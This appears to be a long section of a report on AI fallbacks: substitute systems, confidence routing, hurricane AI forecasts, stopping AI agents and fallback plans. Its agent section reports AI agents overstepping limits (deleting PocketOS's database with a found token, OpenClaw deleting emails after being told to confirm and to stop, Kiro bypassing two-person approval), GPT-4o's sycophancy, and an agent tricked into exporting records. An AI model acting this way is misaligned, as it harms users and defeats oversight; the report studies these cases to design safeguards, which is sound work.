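Working without AI can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a clinic has AI available for 950 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, and doctors do 100 of those without it for practice. Going by the two randomised trials, they would miss adenomas in 9 to 14 patients in whom AI would have helped to find them. If the practice completely prevented a six-point decline, it would help 3 of the 50 patients for whom the AI was unavailable. On these figures, practising on patients does more harm than good unless the AI is often unavailable. Doctors could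 practise on recorded procedures instead. For still images, they could write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which takes longer but still gives the patient the benefit of both.

Drills test the whole fallback at once. If the office switches off its AI for one hour, 250 cases arrive and staff complete 50. One person needs a full day to review the other 200 once the AI is back, so the drill adds fairly little work. It might show that people who haven't handled a case alone for a year complete 25 a day instead of 40, or that they no longer have access to the records they need. Staff can prepare for an announced drill, which may make the fallback look better than it is.

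Bainbridge recommended simulators where practice on the real plant was impossible, but she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A drill in which the AI stops also gives staff no practice at noticing wrong outputs, which is the hardest part. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians work without AI, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing. An organisation could at least learn from such audits whether its staff are getting worse at working without AI, even if nobody yet knows how much practice they need.

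An organisation can also keep a few specialists doing the work by hand. They can handle the most urgent cases while the AI is suspended, and teach others. Because they see cases without the AI's suggestions, they may notice errors that everyone else has come to accept. But two such people in the office of ten would complete only 80 average cases a day, and if one resigned, that would fall to 40.

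Ford's experience is the main example, and it supports keeping specialists only indirectly. Ford took three years to assemble its 350 specialists, which is far too long for an organisation whose AI has just failed. It is unknown whether keeping specialists would have cost less than losing and replacing them. ecomento's *Ford-Boss Farley setzt auf Qualität und neue Elektroauto-Plattform* (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, believes the latest improvement in quality will last, although he has seen the company embrace quality and then turn away from it four times since 2007. Specialists are especially easy to cut when the AI is working well, because they seem to have little to do.

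## Switching to another system

An office with too few staff to handle every case themselves may prefer to fall back on another system. A second system can process every case without overtime, but it may make some of the same errors as the first.

### Six substitutes

The table compares six kinds of substitute. The times are rough estimates because they depend on how much the organisation has set up in advance.

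| Substitute | What has to stay available | How soon it can take over | Errors it shares with the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | The old version and servers that can run it | Minutes to a day | Most errors that are older than the update |
| Simpler statistical model | Its input data and someone who understands it | At once, if it already runs | Those that come from the same inputs or past data |
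| Fixed rules | Rules that someone keeps up to date | At once | Few, unless the rules rely on the same signal |
| Physics-based model | Measurements, and often a large computer | At once if it runs in parallel, otherwise hours | Those that come from wrong measurements |
| Another supplier's model | A contract, access and tested prompts | Minutes if connected, weeks if not | Often many, because the training data is similar |
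| Ordinary search | A search tool and people to read the results | At once, but each answer takes longer | Mistakes in the documents themselves |

An earlier version of the same model is usually the easiest substitute. It takes the same inputs, gives the same kind of output and has already worked for real users. Switching back to it removes errors that came with an update, but doesn't help with drift, because its training data is no newer.

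A simpler statistical model may share fewer errors with an AI model because it uses less information, but that also makes it less accurate. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has one called CLIPER5, which predicts a hurricane's path from facts such as its current motion and from the behaviour of past storms. It uses no information about the current atmosphere, so errors in wind data don't affect its forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that its three-day forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season were wrong by 544 kilometres on average, more than four times the error of the best AI model. The NHC uses CLIPER5 only as a baseline for judging other forecasts.

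But a simpler system can still make the same mistakes as the one it replaces. A short formula based on the waterworks' vibration records would go wrong with the new bearings just as the larger model did. A fixed rule to open any pump that vibrates at more than 7 millimetres per second would also reproduce the false alerts. A rule to inspect every pump every six weeks would be unaffected because it doesn't use vibration readings. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a substitute that uses a different signal, a pressure sensor that can stop a train door from trapping a passenger whom the camera system has missed.

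A physics-based model uses known laws, such as those governing heat or the movement of air, to calculate what should happen. It can therefore keep working after a statistical pattern has changed, if its measurements and equations are good enough.

Another supplier's language model can take over most tasks that the first one did, but an organisation should test it on questions that the first one got wrong. The organisation also needs permission to send its data to the new supplier, and getting that permission can take longer than connecting the software.

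Ordinary search is useful when people need facts or sources. A search tool that only lists existing documents can't invent a court case, although a document it finds may be wrong. Search tools often use a machine learning model to rank the results, and it may place the relevant document far down the list. Someone also has to read the results, so search replaces only part of what a chatbot does.

### The GPT-4o rollback

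In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to bring back the earlier version within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

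Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company decided the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

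OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. OpenAI had also used such ratings in training, so a good result partly showed that the model had learned to earn them. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon posted examples of excessive praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for deciding to come off their medication.

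By Sunday, after two days of monitoring feedback and internal data, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that chief executive Sam Altman expected paying users to follow later on Tuesday 29 April.

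OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it still had an earlier version that worked in the same product. The system prompt change also helped because it took effect before the rollback was ready. But a rollback reverses good changes along with bad ones, and this update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's use of memory and more recent data.

The old version probably had some sycophancy too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls its behaviour "more balanced", but the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Neither account gives figures for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much better the old one was. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when measurements such as A/B tests look good.

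### Routing by confidence

An organisation can also use a substitute only when the AI is unsure. In a design pattern from Microsoft, designers work with engineers to find out how often the system fails at different levels of confidence, then set a threshold where failure becomes too likely or too harmful. When a case crosses the threshold, the system passes it to an older technology, a simpler version of the model or a person. Users may not notice the change if the substitute works almost as well, but when the stakes are high, Microsoft suggests considering whether to tell them or let them choose between the two methods. A person who has to take over needs a clear signal and enough time to react.

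Suppose a company's AI forwards 1,000 customer emails a day to the right department and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. The company ranks the emails by the AI's confidence. The 800 most confident decisions include 16 errors, or 2%. The other 200 include 34 errors, or 17%. For those 200, the company instead asks the customer to choose a department from a menu, and 6% choose the wrong one, which makes 12 errors. The new error rate is

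0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The company now has 28 errors a day instead of 50, even though the menu's error rate of 6% is higher than the AI's average of 5%. The menu helps because it replaces the AI in the cases where the AI is wrong 17% of the time. Using the menu for more emails wouldn't necessarily help. If the AI would get 5 of the next 100 emails wrong and the menu would get 6 wrong, the company should leave those emails to the AI.

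The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its correct decisions from its wrong ones. In the next table, the AI always makes 50 errors in total and the menu always makes 12, but the AI's errors are spread differently.

| Error rate in the 800 confident decisions | Errors there | AI errors the menu replaces | Errors from the menu | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 34 | 12 | 28 (2.8%) |
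| 3% | 24 | 26 | 12 | 36 (3.6%) |
| 4% | 32 | 18 | 12 | 44 (4.4%) |
| 4.75% | 38 | 12 | 12 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 12 | 52 (5.2%) |

In the last row, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so the 200 emails that go to the menu are no harder for the AI than the rest. For those emails, the company replaces a 5% error rate with a 6% one and ends up with more errors than before.

The gain can also disappear if the fallback is unreliable on the same cases as the AI. An email that is hard for the AI to route may come from a customer who doesn't know which department to ask for. If 17% of these customers choose the wrong department from the menu, that produces 34 errors and the total stays at 50. The company therefore has to measure the fallback's error rate on the cases that the AI would hand over.

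Good calibration isn't enough for routing. An AI that reports 95% confidence for every email and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use its confidence to choose which emails to send to the menu. The company can test whether confidence is useful for routing by checking 100 confident and 100 unconfident decisions. In the first row of the table, it would expect about 2 errors among the confident decisions and 17 among the others. If it found about 5 in each group, it would have no reason to route by confidence.

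Correlation errors are especially likely to escape this kind of routing. A model that has learned to associate strong vibration with failure may be most confident about the pumps that vibrate most, including healthy ones with the new bearings. Designers can instead look for unusual inputs. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests that a train could stop relying on its obstacle detector when camera images are very dark or blurred, however confident the detector is.

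### AI and physics in weather forecasting

Weather services often run both an AI model and a physics-based model for every forecast. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI forecasting system (AIFS) into regular service alongside its physics-based system (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025). The IFS calculates the weather from the laws of physics at points about 9 kilometres apart, while the AIFS uses patterns learned from past weather on a 28-kilometre grid. By July, ECMWF also had an AI version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) says this version is more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

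The two systems aren't fully independent. Each AIFS forecast starts from the IFS's estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations. If that estimate is wrong, both forecasts start from the same error. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that AI weather models mostly depend on physics-based data for both training and forecasting. ECMWF could go back to the IFS if the AIFS failed, but it couldn't shut down the whole IFS to save money, because the AIFS needs it.

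A physics-based model can also be too slow to help with the current forecast. The American GFS model's noon run, for example, finishes at about 16:00, an hour after the NHC publishes the forecast it would have informed. Forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run and shift its predicted path to match the storm's position at noon.

The NHC first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. The table gives average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms that season, converted from the nautical miles that Cangialosi and colleagues report.

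| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 49 km | 77 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| NHC official forecast | 58 km | 91 km | 151 km | 312 km |
| HCCA (weighted blend of models) | 58 km | 97 km | 162 km | 301 km |
| ECMWF (physics) | 70 km | 121 km | 190 km | 323 km |
| GFS (physics) | 85 km | 146 km | 238 km | 671 km |
| CLIPER5 (simple statistics) | 164 km | 354 km | 544 km | 794 km |

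DeepMind's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based two-day forecasts. At five days DeepMind's model had lost its advantage, and the blend and the official forecast were slightly more accurate. The GFS was not much better than CLIPER5 at that range, so a forecaster who switched from an AI model to the GFS would probably have done worse. These figures cover one season, excluding its first two storms, for which DeepMind's model wasn't available.

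When models disagree, National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters often blend them. HCCA does this mathematically, weighting its component models by past performance and correcting their known biases. Blending works well if the models err in different directions. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors.

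Forecasters also avoid following every change in a model. During Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, DeepMind's average track suddenly moved from the northeastern side of the range of forecasts to the southwestern side. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center moved the official track only slightly, because people planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only about 20 kilometres.

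Three days before Hurricane Isaias made landfall in October 2026, the main physics-based models predicted that it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted Florida. Averaging these forecasts would have put landfall between the two areas, where neither had predicted it. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the National Hurricane Center stayed close to DeepMind's forecast from the start. Its director, Michael Brennan, said this was because the AI models had changed less from run to run than the physics-based ones and had proved reliable so far.

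Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. DeepMind's model predicted its path correctly, but according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), the National Hurricane Center's forecast of the storm's strength was 20% to 40% more accurate. A likely reason, given in Kieu's *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (2026), is that predicting strength requires detailed data from inside storms, and direct observations are sparse over the open ocean. Developers therefore also train models on physics-based simulations, which contain approximations.

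One correct forecast doesn't justify always following DeepMind's model. Brennan told reporters that it had done poorly on the path of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong. A hurricane specialist quoted by Gizmodo said the GFS kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, with an average five-day error of more than 800 kilometres.

When forecasts disagree, forecasters can compare each model's record on earlier storms and check its forecast against new measurements. They can't settle the disagreement by examining the AI's reasons. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) quotes hurricane specialist Michael Lowry as saying that nobody knows why these models get a forecast right or wrong. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), NHC operations chief Dan Brown says that specialists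 use aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. Forecasters can check the models this way because they run them in parallel and learn within days where each storm went, whereas many other organisations never find out what their second system would have done.

### How switching fails

A backup system can be accurate and still cause errors if other software misreads its output. Suppose a company's AI reads amounts from invoices and writes a thousand and ninety dollars as "1,090". The backup writes "1.090", the usual format in Germany. The payment program accepts the figure and pays $1.09. An error message would be safer because someone would notice it. Risk scores can cause the same problem because a score of 80 may mean a high risk in one model and a moderate risk in another.

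Organisations can prevent some of these problems by having both systems use the same format before they need to switch. ECMWF chose the encoding software for the second version of the AIFS so that its files would match a format the IFS was about to adopt.

Staff may also spend months adjusting a prompt until one language model stops making a certain mistake, then find that another model responds to it differently. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests of AI reviewers, the same detailed instructions helped Gemini 3.1 Pro far more than GPT-5.5 with the astrophysics papers. A company that plans to switch models should keep a separate prompt for each and test both on the same questions.

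The model a company uses can change without the company knowing. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce its April 2025 update to ChatGPT in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Anyone who had adjusted a prompt to the old version had to notice the difference in the answers. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every week would help reveal such a change.

Fixed rules become outdated while nobody uses them. For example, an insurer's old rulebook might send every claim above $5,000 to a senior assessor. If repair costs have risen by 40% since the rule was written, damage that once cost $3,600 to repair now costs $5,040, so senior assessors will receive many claims the rule was never meant to cover. Staff using the rules every day would have complained and had the limit raised. If the rulebook is unused, someone needs to test it on recent claims from time to time.

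Microsoft also warns of fallbacks that start too late or don't solve the original problem. If a faulty data feed caused the first system's errors, a backup that uses the same feed will make errors too. When control passes to a person, the signal may be easy to miss, or the person may not know what to do next.

Most of these faults are easy to find by running the backup on real cases before anyone depends on it. The company that sorts emails could run its backup in silent mode on 1% of them every day, or about 300 emails a month. If it expects the backup to get 6% wrong, it should find about 18 errors, and 45 would show that the backup is much worse than that. The test would also reveal an expired password or a missing permission.

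Testing a backup system with ten emails a day doesn't show whether it can handle a thousand. To find out, the company has to send it the full load for an hour or so, ideally at a busy time. A backup that passes this test may still be overloaded when a popular AI service fails, because the service's other customers may switch to the same backup at the same time.

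## Stopping and undoing what AI agents have done

Switching to a better system prevents new errors but does not undo earlier ones. An AI agent may already have sent a payment or deleted a file by the time anyone checks its work.

Suppose the waterworks lets its maintenance model stop pumps and order parts. When pump 14 vibrates, the model stops it and orders a bearing. A mechanic who later finds the old bearing clean can reject the alert, but that doesn't restart the pump or cancel the order. An intervention works only if

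time to notice + time to stop < time until the action is final.

If a supplier ships four hours after an AI agent places an order, and mechanics need an hour to cancel it, the mechanics have three hours to notice a wrong order. If they read the agent's log every eight hours, they will catch about three in eight wrong orders in time, but if they read it every three hours, they can cancel them all.

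### What 695 incidents show

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked 950 candidates against news reports and kept 695. They identified 12 kinds of failure in these incidents, revising the definitions more than sixteen times. The table shows the four kinds that concern what happens after an error.

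| | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |
| Error went undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Attempted stop or handover failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Low autonomy means the user took part in each step, and high autonomy means the agent made decisions and acted on them itself. One incident can belong to several categories, so the four counts can't be added together.

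Users ran out of time in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. The difference partly follows from the definitions, because an agent that acts between two points of user involvement gives users less opportunity to intervene. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the difference may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report.

The counts don't measure how often agents fail. News reports over-represent severe cases and consumer products, and nobody counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. Even the 152 errors counted as undetected were eventually found. In one case, a coding agent from Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

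The search also missed relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 of the 2,775 did. None of the 23 required a new category. Two researchers independently classified 139 incidents and largely agreed, but both relied on the same reports, which can be incomplete or wrong.

### The PocketOS database

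PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. A single request erased the live database in nine seconds.

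Crane had no chance to see or stop the deletion, because neither the agent nor Railway asked for confirmation. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, as drivers arrived to collect their cars, he helped rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

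Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the recovery. The company keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the whole database itself. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. It was reversible, but Crane didn't know that and couldn't reverse it himself.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed and the website didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in the test environment might have prevented the deletion.

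At the time, Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours but carried out requests sent directly by software at once. It has since extended the delay to those requests, so a company that noticed a deletion after ten minutes would now have time to stop it. But a company that closes for the weekend could still notice too late, because a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon disappears on Sunday afternoon.

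### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to help manage her email and told it to confirm before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox, however, the agent began deleting emails without asking. Ahmed (2026) writes in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the real inbox was too large for the confirmation safeguard, and mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens the earlier part of a conversation to fit a model's limited memory, and can drop instructions.

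Yue could watch the deletion happen. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent's commands, including one to move everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then told it not to do that and sent several other messages, but the deletions continued until she ran to her computer and ended the program.

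PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to Yue saying that the word "stop" would have ended the run, and notes that she never sent it on its own. In a release a day or so later, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to its stop commands. A command still has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my emails" would presumably reach the model as an ordinary message. People in a hurry are unlikely to remember which wording works.

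It is unclear how much Yue lost. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails could not be recovered, but the command in the screenshot only moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The story also relies on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer cautions that it may not be real.

### The telecommunications dispatch bot

Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending technicians to customers by mistake, although staff tried to stop it. The AI Incident Database has only one report on this incident, *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), a copy of a blog post whose writer claims to have witnessed the failure. The post gives a different reason why the company couldn't stop the bot.

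The company introduced the bot in early 2018 to cut operating costs by more than 25%. The bot received every network fault and first tried to repair it remotely. If that failed, it sent a technician or passed the case to a person. Within weeks the company noticed that technicians were making too many visits. Its staff later found that some faults needed human judgement and that the bot had not recognised this.

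The company could have switched the bot off, but only for all faults at once, and it had already let go the staff who would have handled them. So the bot kept running during a repair project that lasted more than a year, at an alleged cost of about $11 million. Nobody could undo the visits that technicians had already made.

If the post is accurate, the company lacked a fallback and a way to switch off part of the system, but the bot did not ignore a stop command. Wang and colleagues count it among the 42 cases in which an attempted stop or handover failed, so that category includes staffing problems as well as technical ones. The only source doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the details.

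### Limits and stops outside the model

PocketOS and Yue had both given their agents written safety rules. Crane calls such rules advisory, and Wang and colleagues likewise point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions. Permissions are stronger, because an agent whose token doesn't allow deletions can't delete anything, however it interprets its task. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If its permissions had only allowed it to search, it would have returned a list instead.

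A user also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading or obeying a message. She can end the program, lock its account or cancel its access tokens. Ending the program on a laptop doesn't recall a request that has already reached another company's server, while cancelling a token blocks later requests from any computer. The control also has to be within reach. Yue had only her phone, and her control was on a computer elsewhere.

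Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new errors. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, the person who takes over may pay it again. That person needs to know which steps the agent completed.

### Backups and logs

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it too. Keeping the copy on another disk isn't enough if the same token gives access to both. The copy also has to be recent, and staff have to know how to restore it. A company that makes a separate copy every night loses at most about a day of data, whereas PocketOS would have lost three months of data if Railway had not recovered the database.

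Some actions can't be reversed from a backup. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. The agent couldn't restore that person's place. The gym perhaps could have, but the member had never dealt with the agent and might not have known whom to ask.

An action log records each request, when the agent made it, which permission it used and what happened. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence, because a model's explanation may not match what caused the action. The deletion request, which Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce, is better evidence.

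Logs help people repair damage but may come too late to prevent it. In another of the 695 incidents, someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. For large exports, software could write the log entry first and hold the request until someone has read the entry.

### Staged release

An organisation can give an agent a little real work at first and add more as it proves reliable. Suppose a dispatch bot sends an unnecessary technician for one fault in ten. It would waste 100 visits a day if it handled all of a company's 1,000 daily faults, but only five if it handled 50. The staff who deal with the other 950 could also easily take those 50 back. The Australian company couldn't do this because every fault had to go through the bot.

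Yue also started small, but then moved from a test inbox straight to her full one. The fault appeared only with a larger inbox, so she couldn't have found it during her weeks of successful testing. A safer next step would have been to let the agent label, but not delete, a few hundred real emails.

People can also stage individual changes. Railway, for example, lets users collect changes to a project and review the differences before any take effect. This gives people time to notice an error, unless the agent can bypass the review by sending its requests another way, as one did at PocketOS.

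### Approval and routine consent

Many agent products ask a person to approve certain steps. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent may skip this checkpoint, that the checkpoint may be missing for the one step that matters, or that the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

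Finally, operators can start approving requests out of habit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on human oversight and automation bias for this, rather than their own incidents. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. An operator who reads each request for 20 seconds would spend more than an hour a day on them and see a harmful one about once every five days.

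One option is for an agent to ask for approval only before steps that can't be undone. Suppose it takes 200 steps a day, only four of them are irreversible, and all the harmful steps are among those four. Over five days, the reviewer gets 20 requests, one of them harmful. She can spend five minutes on each, which takes 20 minutes a day. The other 196 daily steps then need a reliable way to undo them.

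To prevent agents from skipping approval or giving it themselves, Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that no agent can give, such as typing the volume's name or replying by text message or email. Some of these are safer than others, since an agent can type a name, and one that manages its user's inbox could answer the email.

Delays and backups work even when the person who approved a step wasn't paying attention. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. This gives people a second chance to notice a mistake, but it doesn't help with a payment or message that can't be recalled.

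Wang and colleagues argue against relying on approval steps as complete protection, but they don't reject them. An organisation can test its own approval step by occasionally inserting a harmful request and counting how often operators refuse it, with the software set not to carry out the request even if they approve it.

It may also help to show the operator the result of each step instead of only a request. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) built a robot that tightens the bolts joining two pipes. It pauses after each step until an operator approves the result. She can see live video from a camera on the robot's arm, the forces and the tightening torque. If the tool is in the wrong position, she can take over with a hand control that lets her feel the contact forces.

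The researchers tested the system with several faults, including wrong bolt positions, and report that it improved fault detection and the operator's awareness of the situation. But they simulated the position errors, and did not build or test the vision system that would locate the bolts and detect its own mistakes. The trial therefore can't show how often the robot would need help, or whether an operator would still look closely after approving hundreds of correctly tightened bolts.

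## Written fallback plans and the rules that require them

A written fallback plan settles in advance who may switch off a failing system and what should replace it, because someone who notices the failure late in the evening has little time to find out. The plan should also cover what triggers a suspension, which cases the fallback handles first, whom to inform, how to review past outputs and when to resume using the system.

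### A plan for an insurer

Suppose an insurer's model decides 1,000 home claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. About 50 of the claims concern water damage, and the policy covers burst pipes but not floods. In past claims, mostly flood victims mentioned how deep the water was, so the model learned to associate depth with floods. Then a new online form starts asking every customer for the depth. The model now misclassifies many burst pipes as floods and wrongly refuses 15 of the 50 claims each day.

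| Question | The insurer's plan |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An error rate above 10% in the daily audit, or five successful appeals in a week about one type of claim |
| Who may suspend the model? | The claims manager on duty, for any type of claim, without asking anyone |
| What takes over? | Staff decide the affected claims. If nobody knows the cause, they also decide every claim the model would refuse |
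| Which cases come first? | Customers who can't live in their homes, then other urgent repairs, then the rest |
| Who is told? | Claims staff within the hour, the software supplier that day, regulators as the law requires, and customers whose claims are late or reopened |
| What happens to past decisions? | Staff hold unsent refusals, save the records, find the first affected day and reopen the claims most likely to be wrong |
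| When does use resume? | When engineers have removed the cause and the model gets under 6% of water claims wrong during two weeks in silent mode. The head of claims decides |

The plan needs its second trigger because the new fault raises the overall error rate only from 2% to about 3.4%. If one in ten wrongly refused customers appeals, the fault leads to seven or eight successful appeals a week, compared with about one every two weeks before. But an appeal takes about six weeks to settle, so the second trigger is met only in the eighth week.

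Deciding the 50 water claims by hand takes ten staff hours a day, at 12 minutes a claim. The plan should name who will do this work, and the insurer should test their capacity and any backup software in advance.

### Authority to suspend

The insurer lets more people stop the model than restart it. If a manager suspends it for water claims without good reason, the insurer loses about ten hours of staff time a day. If someone restarts it too early, another 15 customers a day receive a wrong refusal.

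The plan also needs to name a deputy for every hour the model runs, because a manager who works 40 hours a week is absent for 76% of the week. Whoever is on duty should be able to switch off one type of claim without calling an engineer. The Australian company with the dispatch bot reportedly had no such partial switch.

A manager may also hesitate to suspend the system if her bonus depends on how quickly the department settles claims. The insurer can reduce this pressure by leaving suspension days out of her targets. It should still record each suspension and its reason, because frequent needless suspensions would show that the trigger is too sensitive.

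### Finding the affected period

After suspending the model, staff should first hold any unsent refusals and save the records, including the model version and the information it received. If an engineer repairs the model before saving the old version, the error may be impossible to reproduce.

Next, staff have to find out when the errors began, which may be long before anyone noticed them. Suppose the last detailed audit of water claims, 80 working days earlier, found nothing unusual. Staff can take 20 water claims from a day in the middle of that period and decide them again. If three or more of the original decisions were wrong, the fault had probably begun by then, and staff next test a day in the middle of the earlier half. Otherwise, they test one in the middle of the later half. Each test halves the interval, so five tests narrow it to two or three days. Staff recheck 100 claims in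 total, which takes about 20 hours.

A single test can mislead, because even if the model wrongly refuses 30% of water claims, a sample of 20 has about a 4% chance of containing fewer than three errors. Staff should therefore take another sample on each side of the date they arrive at, and compare that date with a list of changes to forms, software and suppliers. Here, they find that the new form went online 38 working days before the suspension.

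This method assumes that the errors began suddenly and continued. At the waterworks, mechanics fitted the new bearings over several months, so the errors had no single start date. Staff can then sample month by month, working backwards until the error rate is no longer clearly above normal. For a fault that comes and goes, like the misrouted requests to Claude, they need a record of which outputs passed through the faulty part.

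The affected period can also continue after the suspension. A refusal from that morning may still be waiting in a mail queue, or another department may have copied it into its own records.

### Choosing which cases to reopen

The model decided 38,000 claims during those 38 days. Suppose it refused 760 water claims, and 570 of those were valid. The table below compares the groups of claims that staff could reopen, assuming one person reviews 40 claims a day.

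| Group | Claims | Share wrong | Staff days needed | Errors per staff day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused water claims | 760 | 75% | 19 | 30 |
| Paid water claims | 1,140 | 1% | 28.5 | 0.4 |
| All other claims | 36,100 | 2% | 902.5 | 0.8 |

The insurer should reopen all 760 refused water claims, starting with customers who still have no repairs or whose right to appeal is about to expire. It can review a random sample of claims from the other two groups. If many errors in the sample have something in common, the fault is wider than staff thought, and they need to reopen more claims.

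Waiting for customers to complain would correct few of the errors. If customers appealed one in ten wrong refusals, about 57 of the 570 would get their money. The insurer also has a financial reason to wait, since each wrong refusal saves it money. It should therefore count the customer's loss as well as its own when deciding which claims to reopen.

The people who reopen a claim should decide it before they see the model's decision. They should record the old decision, the new one and the reason for any change. The insurer may reasonably choose not to reclaim money it paid by mistake, since customers may have spent it on repairs.

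Staff who correct a wrongly refused insurance claim also need to trace where else the refusal was used. It may have raised the customer's premium or entered the training data for the next model, which may then learn to refuse similar claims.

### European Union rules

A duty to have human oversight is different from a duty to have a working fallback. A hospital can appoint a competent supervisor with the authority to switch off its diagnostic software at any time, and still have too few radiologists to read the scans without it.

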